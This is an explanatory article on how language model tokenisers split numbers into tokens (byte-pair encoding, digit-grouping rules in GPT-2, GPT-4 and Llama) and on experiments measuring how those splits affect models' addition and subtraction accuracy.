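# How language models split numbers into tokens, and the measured effects on arithmetic

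## How a tokeniser turns digits into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a number. Model families differ in how their tokenisers split numbers. The tokeniser of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produces chunks of irregular length. In Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, every digit is a token, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 use chunks of up to three digits. These models receive numbers only as tokens, and in several experiments, changing how numbers were split changed how accurately a model added.

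### Tokens, vocabulary and prediction

Each entry in the vocabulary has an integer label. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). The model uses the integer to look up a row of numerical values in its embedding table. Training adjusts these values, and all later computation starts from them. The model then assigns each entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the answer to a sum appears one token at a time, from left to right.

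The integer labels carry no information about the digits inside a token. *GPT-2 Tokenizer with unmerged digits*, a page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives an example. GPT-2's tokeniser turns 123.45 into the labels 10163, 13 and 2231, which stand for 123, the decimal point and 45. A modified version without multi-digit tokens gives the six labels 16, 17, 18, 13, 19 and 20. The label 10163 doesn't show that its token starts with the digit 1 (label 16), or that 123 is one more than 122. The model has to learn such facts from the texts in which the token occurs.

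### Byte-pair encoding

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could spell out rare words. Nearly all current large language models use BPE, according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026).

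BPE has a learning stage and an applying stage. Learning starts from single characters (in practice, single bytes). The algorithm counts all adjacent pairs of tokens in a body of text, replaces every occurrence of the most frequent pair with a new token, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, and outputs that vocabulary and an ordered list of merges.

Suppose the text contains only four numbers: 100 six times, 2010 five times, 2019 four times and 710 three times. The pair 1, 0 occurs 14 times across three of them, more than any other pair, so the tokeniser merges it first. The table shows four merges, with spaces between tokens.

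| Merge | Count of the pair | 100 | 2010 | 2019 | 710 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 1 0 0 | 2 0 1 0 | 2 0 1 9 | 7 1 0 |
| 1 + 0 → 10 | 14 | 10 0 | 2 0 10 | 2 0 1 9 | 7 10 |
| 2 + 0 → 20 | 9 | 10 0 | 20 10 | 20 1 9 | 7 10 |
| 10 + 0 → 100 | 6 | 100 | 20 10 | 20 1 9 | 7 10 |
| 20 + 10 → 2010 | 5 | 100 | 2010 | 20 1 9 | 7 10 |

The vocabulary now has 14 entries, the ten digits plus one for each merge. To tokenise new text, the tokeniser splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The number 2010 becomes one token, but 2011 becomes 20|1|1 because no merge covers 11 or 201. The number 2100 becomes 2|100, and 1020 becomes 10|20. All four numbers have four digits, but each is split differently, only because of how often certain digit strings occurred in the training text. Real tokenisers also split numbers of the same length differently. In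 an example from Karpathy and Turgutlu, GPT-2's tokeniser keeps 127 whole but splits 677 in two.

The 14 entries above would also allow 2010 to be split as 20|10, 2|0|10, or four single digits. The ordered merges select one of these possible splits, and always the same one for the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls that split canonical and points out that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. A trained model can therefore be given a different split of the same number without adding anything to its vocabulary.

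### The rule that comes before BPE

Tokenisers usually split text into pieces with a fixed pattern, the pre-tokenisation rule, and then run BPE on each piece separately, so no token can span two pieces. Sennrich and colleagues blocked merges across word boundaries for speed. GPT-2 later introduced a longer pattern that also separates letters, digits and punctuation from one another.

For numbers, the important part of the pattern is how many digits it allows in one piece. GPT-2's pattern sets no limit, while GPT-4's allows at most three (Dagan, Synnaeve and Roziere, 2024, *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*). The later GPT-4o pattern has the same limit. In an example from Schmidt and colleagues, it cuts 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7 before BPE makes any merges.

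This rule has more influence on the final tokens than BPE does. In *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained BPE tokenisers on one gigabyte of text, with vocabularies of about 41,000 to 131,000 entries, and applied them to five gigabytes of other text. Well over 90% of the pieces came out as a single token. BPE did not affect the token boundaries for those pieces, because it merged each one back into a whole.

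That figure covers all kinds of text. When numbers are first cut into pieces of at most three digits, only 1,110 different pieces are possible. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every one of them, so BPE never splits a piece further. Without the limit, a seven-digit piece can be any of ten million strings. Nearly all of these are too rare to have their own token, so where they are split depends on which merges BPE happened to learn.

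The pattern "sets an upper bound on which tokens can form" (*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026), and a tokeniser may stay well below that bound. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained tokenisers with several algorithms and patterns. Five of them used UnigramLM, an alternative to BPE that starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. None of the five learned a token longer than one digit, whatever the pattern allowed. BPE tokenisers with a pattern that permits groups of three did learn the three-digit tokens. So a three-digit limit produces three-digit chunks only if the algorithm learns tokens up to that limit. BPE does, and nearly every large model uses BPE, so the pattern is usually a good guide to how a model splits numbers.

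### One number, four ways

The number 1234567 can reach a model in these forms:

- **Pure BPE splitting**, with no special rule for digits: 12|345|67. This cut is only an illustration. The real one depends on the vocabulary, and another seven-digit number may come out quite differently.
- **Single-digit splitting**: 1|2|3|4|5|6|7.
- **Three-digit chunks with left-to-right (L2R) grouping**: 123|456|7.
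- **Three-digit chunks with right-to-left (R2L) grouping**: 1|234|567.

A simple pattern produces left-to-right (L2R) grouping. The tokeniser scans from the left and takes three digits whenever it can, so any shorter group comes last. Zheng and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 therefore splits 1000000 into 100|000|0, whereas right-to-left (R2L) grouping would give 1|000|000. A tokeniser can produce R2L grouping while still scanning from the left. The pattern in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* does this by taking one to three digits only if the number of digits left after them is a multiple of three, which puts the cuts where thousands separators would go.

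L2R and R2L grouping use the same vocabulary but give a token different values. Under L2R grouping, the token 123 is worth 1,230,000 at the start of 1234567, 123,000 at the start of 123456 and 12,300 at the start of 12345. The multiplier can be any power of ten, depending on the number's length. Under R2L grouping, the multiplier is always a power of a thousand (one, a thousand, a million and so on). As a result, when two numbers of different lengths are added, their chunks line up by place value under R2L grouping but may not under L2R. Direction makes no difference when every digit is its own token.

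### Carries run against the order of writing

In column addition, people line up the numbers with units under units and tens under tens, then add the columns from right to left. If a column adds up to ten or more, they write down the last digit of the total and carry 1 to the next column on the left. A language model that writes its answer in the usual order works in the opposite direction, so it has to fix the leading digits first.

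Changing the last digit of one number in a sum can change the first token of the answer, however the digits are chunked. As an extreme example, 3456789 + 6543210 is 9999999, because every column adds up to nine, but 3456789 + 6543211 is 10000000. The first token changes from 9 to 1 with single digits, from 999 to 100 with L2R chunks, and from 9 to 10 with R2L chunks.

A column whose digits add up to ten or more always produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to eight or less never does. A column that adds up to exactly nine produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. If the digits are random, one column in ten adds up to nine, so looking one or two columns to the right is usually enough to tell whether a carry is coming. Sums with several columns in a row that add up to nine are harder.

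Some training studies avoid the conflict by writing numbers backwards. 1234567 becomes 7654321, so the model first produces the units digit of an answer, which needs no carry. Singh and Strouse cite two 2023 papers, one by Zhou and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues, which found that models learn addition better this way because the procedure is simpler. Reversing the digits differs from R2L grouping, which keeps them in their normal order and moves only the boundaries between tokens. A model with R2L chunks still writes 1, then 234, then 567, so it has to anticipate carries from chunks it has not yet written.

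### Fewer tokens per number, more tokens to learn

A seven-digit number takes seven tokens when split into single digits and three when split into chunks of up to three digits. Sennrich and colleagues described the general trade-off for words, in which a smaller vocabulary makes the text longer and so increases both computing time and the distance over which a network has to pass information. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose three-digit chunks for compression, since a model can then be trained on more numerical data with the same number of tokens. A number split into fewer tokens also takes a model fewer steps to write.

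Splitting numbers into longer chunks requires more number tokens. Single-digit splitting needs 10, while chunks of up to three digits need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110. This count includes strings such as 07 and 000 as separate tokens, because they occur inside longer numbers. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, so a larger vocabulary also means more parameters, as Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* points out. However, 1,110 entries take up little space, about 1% of GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277.

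The bigger drawback is probably that three-digit tokens are harder to learn. In random numbers, a given digit fills one position in ten but a given three-digit group fills only one in a thousand, so the model gets far fewer examples of each token. There are also a million possible pairs of three-digit groups to add, compared with 100 pairs of single digits. A model may find regularities among the tokens instead of memorising every pair, but with single digits the written form already shows much of that regularity. Longer groups would quickly make matters worse. A limit of four digits would require 11,110 number tokens, and a limit of five would require 111,110, more than GPT-4's entire vocabulary.

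## Irregular number chunks in GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 and GPT-3 use pure BPE splitting, so even neighbouring numbers can be split differently. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser splits 2249 into 2|249, 2250 into 22|50 and 2251 into 225|1, according to Millidge's blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023).

### Numbers with their own token

Millidge ran the integers up to 10,000 through the tokeniser and found that 916 of them are single tokens, which take up almost 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary. These include every integer up to 521. Many of the larger ones are numbers that people write often, including every year from 1930 to 2020. The years probably stop there because GPT-2 dates from 2019, when people had written much less about later years. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), a later post on the same blog, reports that 10000 also has its own token.

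In other cases, there is no obvious reason why one number has a token and another doesn't. Singh and Strouse checked all the three-digit strings and found that GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for 710 but none for 711. Nearly all multiples of ten had a token, but they saw no other clear structure and attributed the gaps to the way BPE builds its vocabulary.

### A space in front changes the split

Millidge's counts appear to be for numbers with nothing in front of them. In running text, a number usually follows a space, and GPT-2's tokeniser often makes that space part of the next token, as Karpathy and Turgutlu explain. BPE treats 362 with a space in front as a different string from 362 alone, so it may apply different merges.

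In the post *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist counted the tokens in every number from 0 to 9999, each with a space in front. All one-digit and two-digit numbers are single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two. Of the four-digit numbers, 2.0% are one token, 95.7% are two and 2.4% are three. In total, about 685 numbers below 10,000 are single tokens when they follow a space, compared with the 916 that Millidge found.

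The first number that splits in this count is 362, which becomes 3|62, with the space attached to the 3. Without the space, 362 is a single token, so the second number is two tokens in 400 + 362 but one in 400+362. Capitalization has a similar effect. The model receives "hello", "Hello" and "HELLO" as unrelated tokens and has to learn from its training text that they are the same word.

The place where a number splits also varies. With a space in front, 485 becomes 48|5 but 495 becomes 4|95. The number 2500 stays whole, 3500 becomes 35|00 and 4500 becomes 4|500. Only the four-digit numbers that become three tokens always split in the same places. The smallest is 4761, which becomes 4|76|1.

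### Why irregular chunks make addition harder

Column addition applies the same rule to every column, but it requires matching digits by place value. In 2249, the hundreds digit is the first digit of the second token. In 2250 it is the last digit of the first token, and in 2251 it is the middle digit of the first token. A model therefore can't locate the hundreds digit by a fixed position in the tokens, even in numbers of the same length.

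A four-digit number with two tokens can split after its first, second or third digit. If both addends and the answer in an addition problem are such numbers, their splits can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and numbers with one or three tokens add more. If the tokenizer always used single digits, or always used three-digit chunks, there would be only one combination. Irregular splitting divides the training examples among many cases, and what the model learns from one may not carry over to another.

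Irregular splits also make answers harder to write. To write an answer in its usual tokens, the model has to compute the last digit before it writes the first token, even when the sum involves no carries. For example, 1120+1129, 1120+1130 and 1120+1131 equal 2249, 2250 and 2251, and with the splits above, these answers begin with the tokens 2, 22 and 225.

Short numbers pose a different problem because many are single tokens. In 54 + 72 = 126, each number is one token, so the model receives no separate digits to add. Millidge concludes that GPT-2 must memorise almost all two-digit sums and most three-digit ones.

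That conclusion is probably too strong. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from a test found only 17, although the search covered just two ways of writing a sum. GPT-3's wrong answers often left out a carry, which suggests that the model was attempting a calculation.

Models also learn something about the digits inside a token. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding alone. The classifiers were nearly perfect for language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The remainder after division by 10 is the number's last digit, so the models must have learned that digit from ordinary text.

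Representing each number as a single token does not guarantee that a model learns a general method. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained models only on sums in which every number was a single token. When they ran one common training algorithm twice from different random starting points, only one of the two models eventually learned to solve new sums.

### Other models with irregular splits

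Pure BPE splitting was common for several years. Singh and Strouse list it as the method used in DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022), EleutherAI's GPT-J (2021), Anthropic's Claude 2.1 (2023), and the first version of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo (2024).

Claude's method of splitting numbers was inferred from its tokeniser's output. The tokeniser's vocabulary of about 65,000 entries includes more three-digit strings than GPT-3's, but the missing ones are just as irregular, and four-digit numbers again split in several ways.

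*Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, also lists EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's OPT and Microsoft's Phi-2 among the models with irregular number chunks. By May 2024, when Millidge returned to the subject in *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), newer models had mostly moved to more regular schemes.

### GPT-3's accuracy by number of digits

The existence of odd splits does not show how much they affect arithmetic. In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist wrote that the splits made arithmetic look harder, but that GPT models had coped well with equally strange splits of words.

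OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gives early accuracy figures. Each of its addition tests had 2,000 random problems, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. Few-shot prompts included some solved examples before the question, and zero-shot prompts included none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, as reprinted in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

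| Digits in each addend (at most) | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9.3 |

Accuracy falls steeply as numbers grow from one token to two or more. But longer numbers also have more columns and more chances for a carry, and any particular long number is rarer in the training text. All the problems used the same tokeniser, so the test can't separate the effect of splitting numbers into tokens from the effects of these other differences.

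Tokenisation was not the only limit on GPT-3's arithmetic. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and fewer than 10% of the longer ones. The largest model, which used the same number splits, did far better on the same problems.

### Changing the written form of numbers

A more direct test is to write the same numbers in forms that force different tokens. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, did this with T5, a Google language model that, like the GPT models, splits numbers irregularly. They took a 220-million-parameter version already trained on general text and trained it further on 1,000 addition problems. They repeated this training with five different sets of problems for each written form and averaged the results. The table shows how they wrote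 832 in each form and how well the model then added.

| Written form | Result |
|---|---|
| 832 | Barely learned two-digit addition; 0% from five digits |
| 8 3 2 | Much better, but fell to 0% at 15 digits |
| 8_3_2 | Much better, but fell to 0% at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 (zeros added to give all numbers the same length) | Better than the two forms above beyond 12 digits; about 20% at 15 |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits; failed from 20 |
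| 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Comparing 832 with 8 3 2 comes close to isolating the effect of tokenisation, because the model, the number of training problems and the digits are the same. In the spaced form, every token contains a single digit. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that plain numbers are harder because a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two, with no regular pattern.

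Spaces also make the text longer, so the model takes more steps to write an answer and can do more computation. The experiment had no separate control for this. However, the form with underscores, which adds a token between digits, gave results similar to those with spaces, so the extra length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

T5 had also already seen plain numbers in pretraining, so the experiment measures how well a pretrained model adapts to a new way of writing numbers. Later studies avoided this problem by training models from scratch with different tokenisers, including GPT-2's.

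The last two forms in the table mark the place value of each digit, for instance by putting 10e2 after the hundreds digit. Their advantage over 8 3 2 therefore comes from added information. With single-digit tokens alone, the model has to count how many digits follow a digit to find its place value, which gets harder as numbers grow.

The size of all these differences depended on the amount of training. In another experiment, with numbers of up to 30 digits, Nogueira and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 problems to 10 million. With the larger set, almost every form gave more than 99.9% accuracy, and plain numbers reached 97.9%. T5 could learn to add irregular chunks, but it needed far more examples.

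### Spaced digits in GPT-2

Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-2 itself. They further trained the smallest version, which has about 117 million parameters, on 12,000 additions of numbers with up to five digits. Every condition used the same pairs of numbers, and the test problems were the ones OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

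In all three conditions, the question contained plain numbers, such as "Compute 1201 plus 1302," but the model learned to write different text after it. In the plain condition, it wrote only the result, 2503. In the spaced condition, it first wrote 1 2 0 1 plus 1 3 0 2 = 2 5 0 3, and then the result. In the third condition, it spelled out the place values ("1 units, 0 tens, 2 hundreds, 1 thousands"), added those and converted the total back into a number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

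| Digits in each addend (at most) | Plain | Spaced | Place values spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.35 | 90.10 | 99.75 |
| 3 | 5.60 | 77.75 | 81.95 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 67.10 | 80.05 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 57.95 | 72.85 |

The gain from spacing is large, but this comparison isolates the effect of tokenisation less well than the T5 experiment does. The spaced model used single-digit tokens, but it also copied out the problem and wrote the answer twice, which gave it more steps in which to compute. Both models received the question in irregular chunks, so the spaced model had to identify the digits in each token to copy 1201 as 1 2 0 1. Its accuracy on long sums means that it usually did so correctly, so GPT-2's difficulty seems to have been in using the digits without writing them out first.

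Putting spaces between digits helped much less with subtraction. Accuracy rose from 22.30% to 45.20% with two digits and from 1.60% to 11.80% with three, but it stayed below 2% with four or five. Spelling out place values raised five-digit accuracy to 75.65%. As with T5, separating the digits removed only part of the difficulty.

Muffo and colleagues also tried the place-value method on GPT-3, with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. GPT-3 solved 3 of 100 two-digit additions and none of the longer ones, much worse than it did with ordinary examples. They suspect that the long prompt distracted the model from the arithmetic and kept it from using sums it had seen in training. Four examples were evidently too few for GPT-3 to learn the method, which GPT-2 had learned from thousands.

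### Spaces and commas as a workaround

Other researchers separated digits simply to keep irregular tokens out of their experiments. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits in their addition problems so that each digit would be its own token. They were testing whether a model adds better when it writes down the intermediate steps, including carries, in what they called a scratchpad. They trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on sums of numbers with up to eight digits.

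Models with a scratchpad learned to add above a certain size, while models without one failed at every size. Both groups received spaced digits, so the experiment measures the effect of the scratchpad but not of the spaces. Single-digit tokens were not enough for these models to learn long addition when they had to give the answer directly, which still required working out the carries before writing the leading digits.

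Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, used the same workaround with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without training it further. Their prompt explained column addition in detail with three worked examples, whose answers had at most five digits. Codex then added almost perfectly, even when the answers had up to 19 digits.

They noticed that commas between the digits worked better for Codex than spaces. Both turn every digit into a separate token, so this difference can't come from irregular chunks. It may come from the way GPT tokenisers handle spaces, though they did not test this. In 1 8 2, the tokens for 8 and 2 include the space before them but the token for 1 may not, so the same digit can have two different tokens. In 1,8,2 every digit has a token without a space. Singh and Strouse later placed commas every three digits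 to change the direction in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits.

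## Single digits and three-digit chunks replace the irregular splits

Between 2022 and 2024, most developers of large language models stopped relying on BPE alone to split numbers. Some gave every digit its own token, and others cut numbers into chunks of up to three digits, counted from the left. Under either scheme, all numbers of the same length split in the same places, so users no longer need to add spaces or commas to make the splits regular.

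### Single digits in PaLM and Llama

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, announced in April 2022, splits numbers into single digits, each its own token. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, suspected that this helped it with mathematics. PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and used an external calculator.

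The digit tokens may have contributed little to the new record. PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and its prompt contained examples with written-out reasoning. Smaller versions of PaLM did much worse on GSM8K, scoring 4.1% with 8 billion parameters and 33.0% with 62 billion (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

Meta's first Llama models, introduced in *LLaMA*, also split all numbers into digits. The paper's description of the tokeniser gives no reason for this. Llama 2 kept the same tokeniser, with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Singh and Strouse also list Mistral's 2023 models as using single digits. The Chinese company 01.AI made the same choice, and wrote in *Yi* (2024) that separate digits should help the model understand numeric data.

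### How the digit-splitting option works

The Llama and Yi tokenisers use BPE as implemented in SentencePiece, an open-source program from Google. Its `split_digits` option makes every digit a separate piece. The option is off by default, according to the release notes on PyUp, but a sample command in NVIDIA's documentation turns it on.

With `split_digits` on, BPE still merges letters into words but never merges two digits, however often they occur together. In the earlier example with 100, 2010, 2019 and 710, this option would block all four merges. A similarly named option, `split_by_number`, separates digits from letters but still lets digits merge with one another. *The training options for the spm_train* shows that it is on by default.

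These tokenisers also separate a number from the space in front of it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Mistral 7B splits 4 into a space token and a 4, and 10 into a space token, a 1 and a 0. A digit therefore has the same token wherever it appears, unlike in GPT-2.

### The cost of single digits

A long number takes up to three times as many tokens in single digits as in three-digit chunks. For example, 31415926535 is 11 tokens in Llama 1 and 4 in Llama 3 (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*).

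Single-digit splitting adds few tokens to ordinary prose, which contains few long numbers, but it adds many more to tables and other numerical data. Llama 1 could process about 2,000 tokens at a time. In a column of ten-digit numbers, each number takes ten tokens and the gap before it takes one more, so about 180 numbers would fit. With three-digit chunks, about 400 would fit.

Single digits save space in the vocabulary. The 1,110 tokens needed for three-digit chunks would have taken up 3.5% of Llama's vocabulary, which is much smaller than GPT-4's.

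### Goat: teaching Llama to add

Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, credited Llama's single-digit tokens for its success at learning addition. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 on about a million computer-generated arithmetic problems. The model learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 16 digits without writing intermediate steps. The numbers had no added spaces, and their digits were in the usual order.

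The table compares the resulting model, Goat, with GPT-4 as of May 2023. GPT-4 had no extra training for the test. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Digits in the two numbers | Addition, GPT-4 | Addition, Goat | Subtraction, GPT-4 | Subtraction, Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (at most) | 94.1 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 98.4 |
| 8 and 8 | 92.1 | 97.8 | 70.5 | 96.8 |
| 16 and 8 | 9.4 | 97.1 | 10.6 | 95.8 |
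| 16 and 16 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 59.6 | 96.3 |

When trained only on eight-digit addition, Goat reached almost perfect accuracy with 100,000 problems and about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. Earlier models had needed a scratchpad to learn sums of that length.

Separate digit tokens were evidently not enough for Goat to add very long numbers reliably or to multiply two four-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell gradually on sums with more than 16 digits, the longest in its training data. Its multiplication accuracy stayed at 0% unless it learned to write out intermediate steps.

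### The comparison with other models

To check their explanation, Liu and Low trained five other models (Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia) on the same problems with the same training settings. All of them struggled, even with addition. Liu and Low give no accuracy figures for them, but report that the five models' loss was significantly higher than Llama's. Loss measures how far a model is from giving the correct tokens a probability of 100%.

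They also listed the token labels each model receives for a few numbers. The table shows the splits that follow from those labels, with spaces between tokens.

| Model | 748 | 7481 | 74815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, ChatGLM | 7 4 8 | 7 4 8 1 | 7 4 8 1 5 |
| GPT-4, Bloom | 748 | 748 1 | 748 15 |
| OPT, GPT-J | 748 | 7 481 | 748 15 |
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX | 7 48 | 7 481 | 7 48 15 |

The splits in the last two rows are irregular, as expected of pure BPE. Bloom splits the example numbers the same way as GPT-4, but there are too few examples to tell whether its tokeniser is regular throughout.

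The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokeniser, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. Meta trained this version of Llama on a trillion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues wrote that OPT, GPT-NeoX and Bloom were not competitive with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM or with Chinchilla, but they found the largest Llama competitive with the best models of the time. Llama may simply have been a better starting point. This is more of a concern because Liu and Low used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, so the results depend heavily on the original model's abilities.

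The loss figures are also hard to compare, because loss is normally an average per token. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on each single-digit token and 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) on each three-digit token. Some of the difference could therefore come from the number of digits per token rather than from how well the models learned. This probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since the loss approaches zero under any scheme once a model has learned to add.

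More training might also have narrowed the gap, as it did for T5 in Nogueira and colleagues' experiments. Liu and Low left for future work a test of their explanation on ChatGLM, which also splits numbers into single digits.

Models with the same tokeniser can get very different scores on mathematics problems. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta averaged the scores of several 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. MPT, which has the same irregular splits as Pythia in Liu and Low's examples, scored 4.9%. Llama 1 scored 6.95% and Llama 2 scored 14.6%. The gap between the two Llama models, which have the same tokeniser, is almost four times the gap between MPT and Llama 1.

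Zhou, Wang and colleagues later experimented with Pythia, one of the models that had performed poorly in Liu and Low's comparison. They trained versions with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on up to 524,288 addition problems. The numbers had up to ten digits and were written in base 10, base 100 or base 1,000, with one token for each place. When the researchers started from models already trained on text, accuracy was similar in all three bases.

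Pythia therefore gained little from single digits compared with regular three-digit groups. But all three conditions split numbers regularly, so the experiment does not show whether Llama's advantage came from regularity.

### Three-digit chunks in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI switched to three-digit chunks with the tokeniser cl100k_base, which gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 use, according to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022, later updated). Two earlier models that people often count as GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, use an older tokeniser with irregular splits.

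Meta adopted three-digit chunks with Llama 3 in 2024. The model's pre-tokenisation rule, in code published by Hugging Face, is almost identical to OpenAI's, with the same parts for words, numbers, punctuation and spaces in the same order. This suggests that Meta adopted OpenAI's whole pattern rather than designing a new rule for numbers.

### Reading the pattern

The website Glama has a copy of the source file that defines OpenAI's tokenisers. In GPT-2's rule, the part for numbers is ` ?\p{N}+`, which takes an optional space and then any number of digits. In cl100k_base, it is essentially `\p{N}{1,3}`. This has two parts:

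- `\p{N}` matches one character that the Unicode standard classes as a number. The digits 0 to 9 are in this class, and so are characters such as ½.
- `{1,3}` allows one, two or three such characters in a row. The software takes as many as it can.

The tokeniser splits 12580 from left to right. The part of the rule for numbers matches up to three digits and takes the longest match, so the first piece is 125. Only two digits are left, so the second piece is 80. BPE then turns each piece into a single token, and the result is 125|80.

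The tokeniser groups digits from the left because its pattern matches regardless of how many digits follow. It would split off 125 whether two or twenty more digits followed.

A pattern that groups digits from the right has to look ahead. Hugging Face used `\d{1,3}(?=(\d{3})*\b)`, where `\d` matches a digit and the part in parentheses requires the digits that follow to form complete groups of three. In 12580, the pattern can't match 125 because the remaining 80 is not a complete group. It matches 12 instead, which leaves 580, so the result is 12|580.

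The new rule also separates digits from the space before them. OpenAI's guide shows the effect on "2 + 2 = 4". GPT-3's tokeniser splits the expression into five tokens. It labels the first 2 as 17 and the second as 362, because the second token includes the preceding space. cl100k_base labels both as 17 and makes the spaces before the second 2 and the 4 separate tokens, which brings the total to seven.

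### Why chunks of three?

OpenAI doesn't explain the three-digit limit in its source file. Compression is a likely reason, as Singh and Strouse suspected, because an answer with fewer tokens costs less to produce. OpenAI also charges customers by the token, so the limit affects what they pay to work with numbers.

Compression explains why OpenAI might prefer three-digit chunks to single digits, but not why it gave up irregular splits, which already used few tokens. Most four-digit numbers take two tokens in GPT-2, and under the new rule they all take two, plus one for any space in front. So OpenAI probably also wanted numbers to split regularly. Singh and Strouse interpret the changes at several companies the same way.

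Larger chunks might make addition easier in one respect. A nine-digit number has eight boundaries between single-digit tokens but only two between three-digit chunks, so a model has fewer carries to pass between tokens. However, it has to learn sums of three-digit groups, and there are far more of these than sums of single digits. Neither OpenAI's file nor Meta's pattern shows whether the companies considered this trade-off.

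### When the chunks line up

Under L2R grouping, whether the chunks of two numbers line up depends on the numbers' lengths. The tokeniser cuts a number every three digits from the left, so the last token of a *d*-digit number holds the remainder of *d* divided by 3, or three digits if the remainder is 0.

The length of that last token determines the place value of every other token. If it has one digit, the token before it represents tens and the one before that represents ten thousands. If it has two digits, the token before it represents hundreds, and if it has three, thousands. So under L2R grouping, the tokens of two numbers line up by place value only if the numbers' digit counts leave the same remainder when divided by 3. A four-digit number lines up with a seven-digit or ten-digit number, but not with a five-digit or six-digit one.

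Under R2L grouping, any two whole numbers line up, because the last token always counts units, the one before it thousands, and so on.

The two addends in a sum have to line up with each other and with the answer. Hugging Face gives the example 3789 + 8791 = 12580. In the table, spaces separate the tokens.

| Number | L2R tokens | Their values | R2L tokens | Their values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3789 | 378 9 | 378 tens, 9 units | 3 789 | 3 thousands, 789 units |
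| 8791 | 879 1 | 879 tens, 1 unit | 8 791 | 8 thousands, 791 units |
| 12580 | 125 80 | 125 hundreds, 80 units | 12 580 | 12 thousands, 580 units |

With R2L grouping, column addition works on whole tokens. The last tokens add up to 1580 (789 + 791), which gives 580 and a carry of 1. The first tokens and the carry add up to 12 (3 + 8 + 1). Each token of the answer depends on the two tokens at the same place value and on the carry.

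With L2R grouping, the addends line up with each other but not with the answer. Adding the last tokens gives 9 + 1 = 10, which is 0 with a carry of 1. Adding the first tokens and the carry gives 378 + 879 + 1 = 1258 tens. The model then has to split 1258 between the answer's two tokens, putting 125 in the first and combining the remaining 8 with the 0 to make the second, 80.

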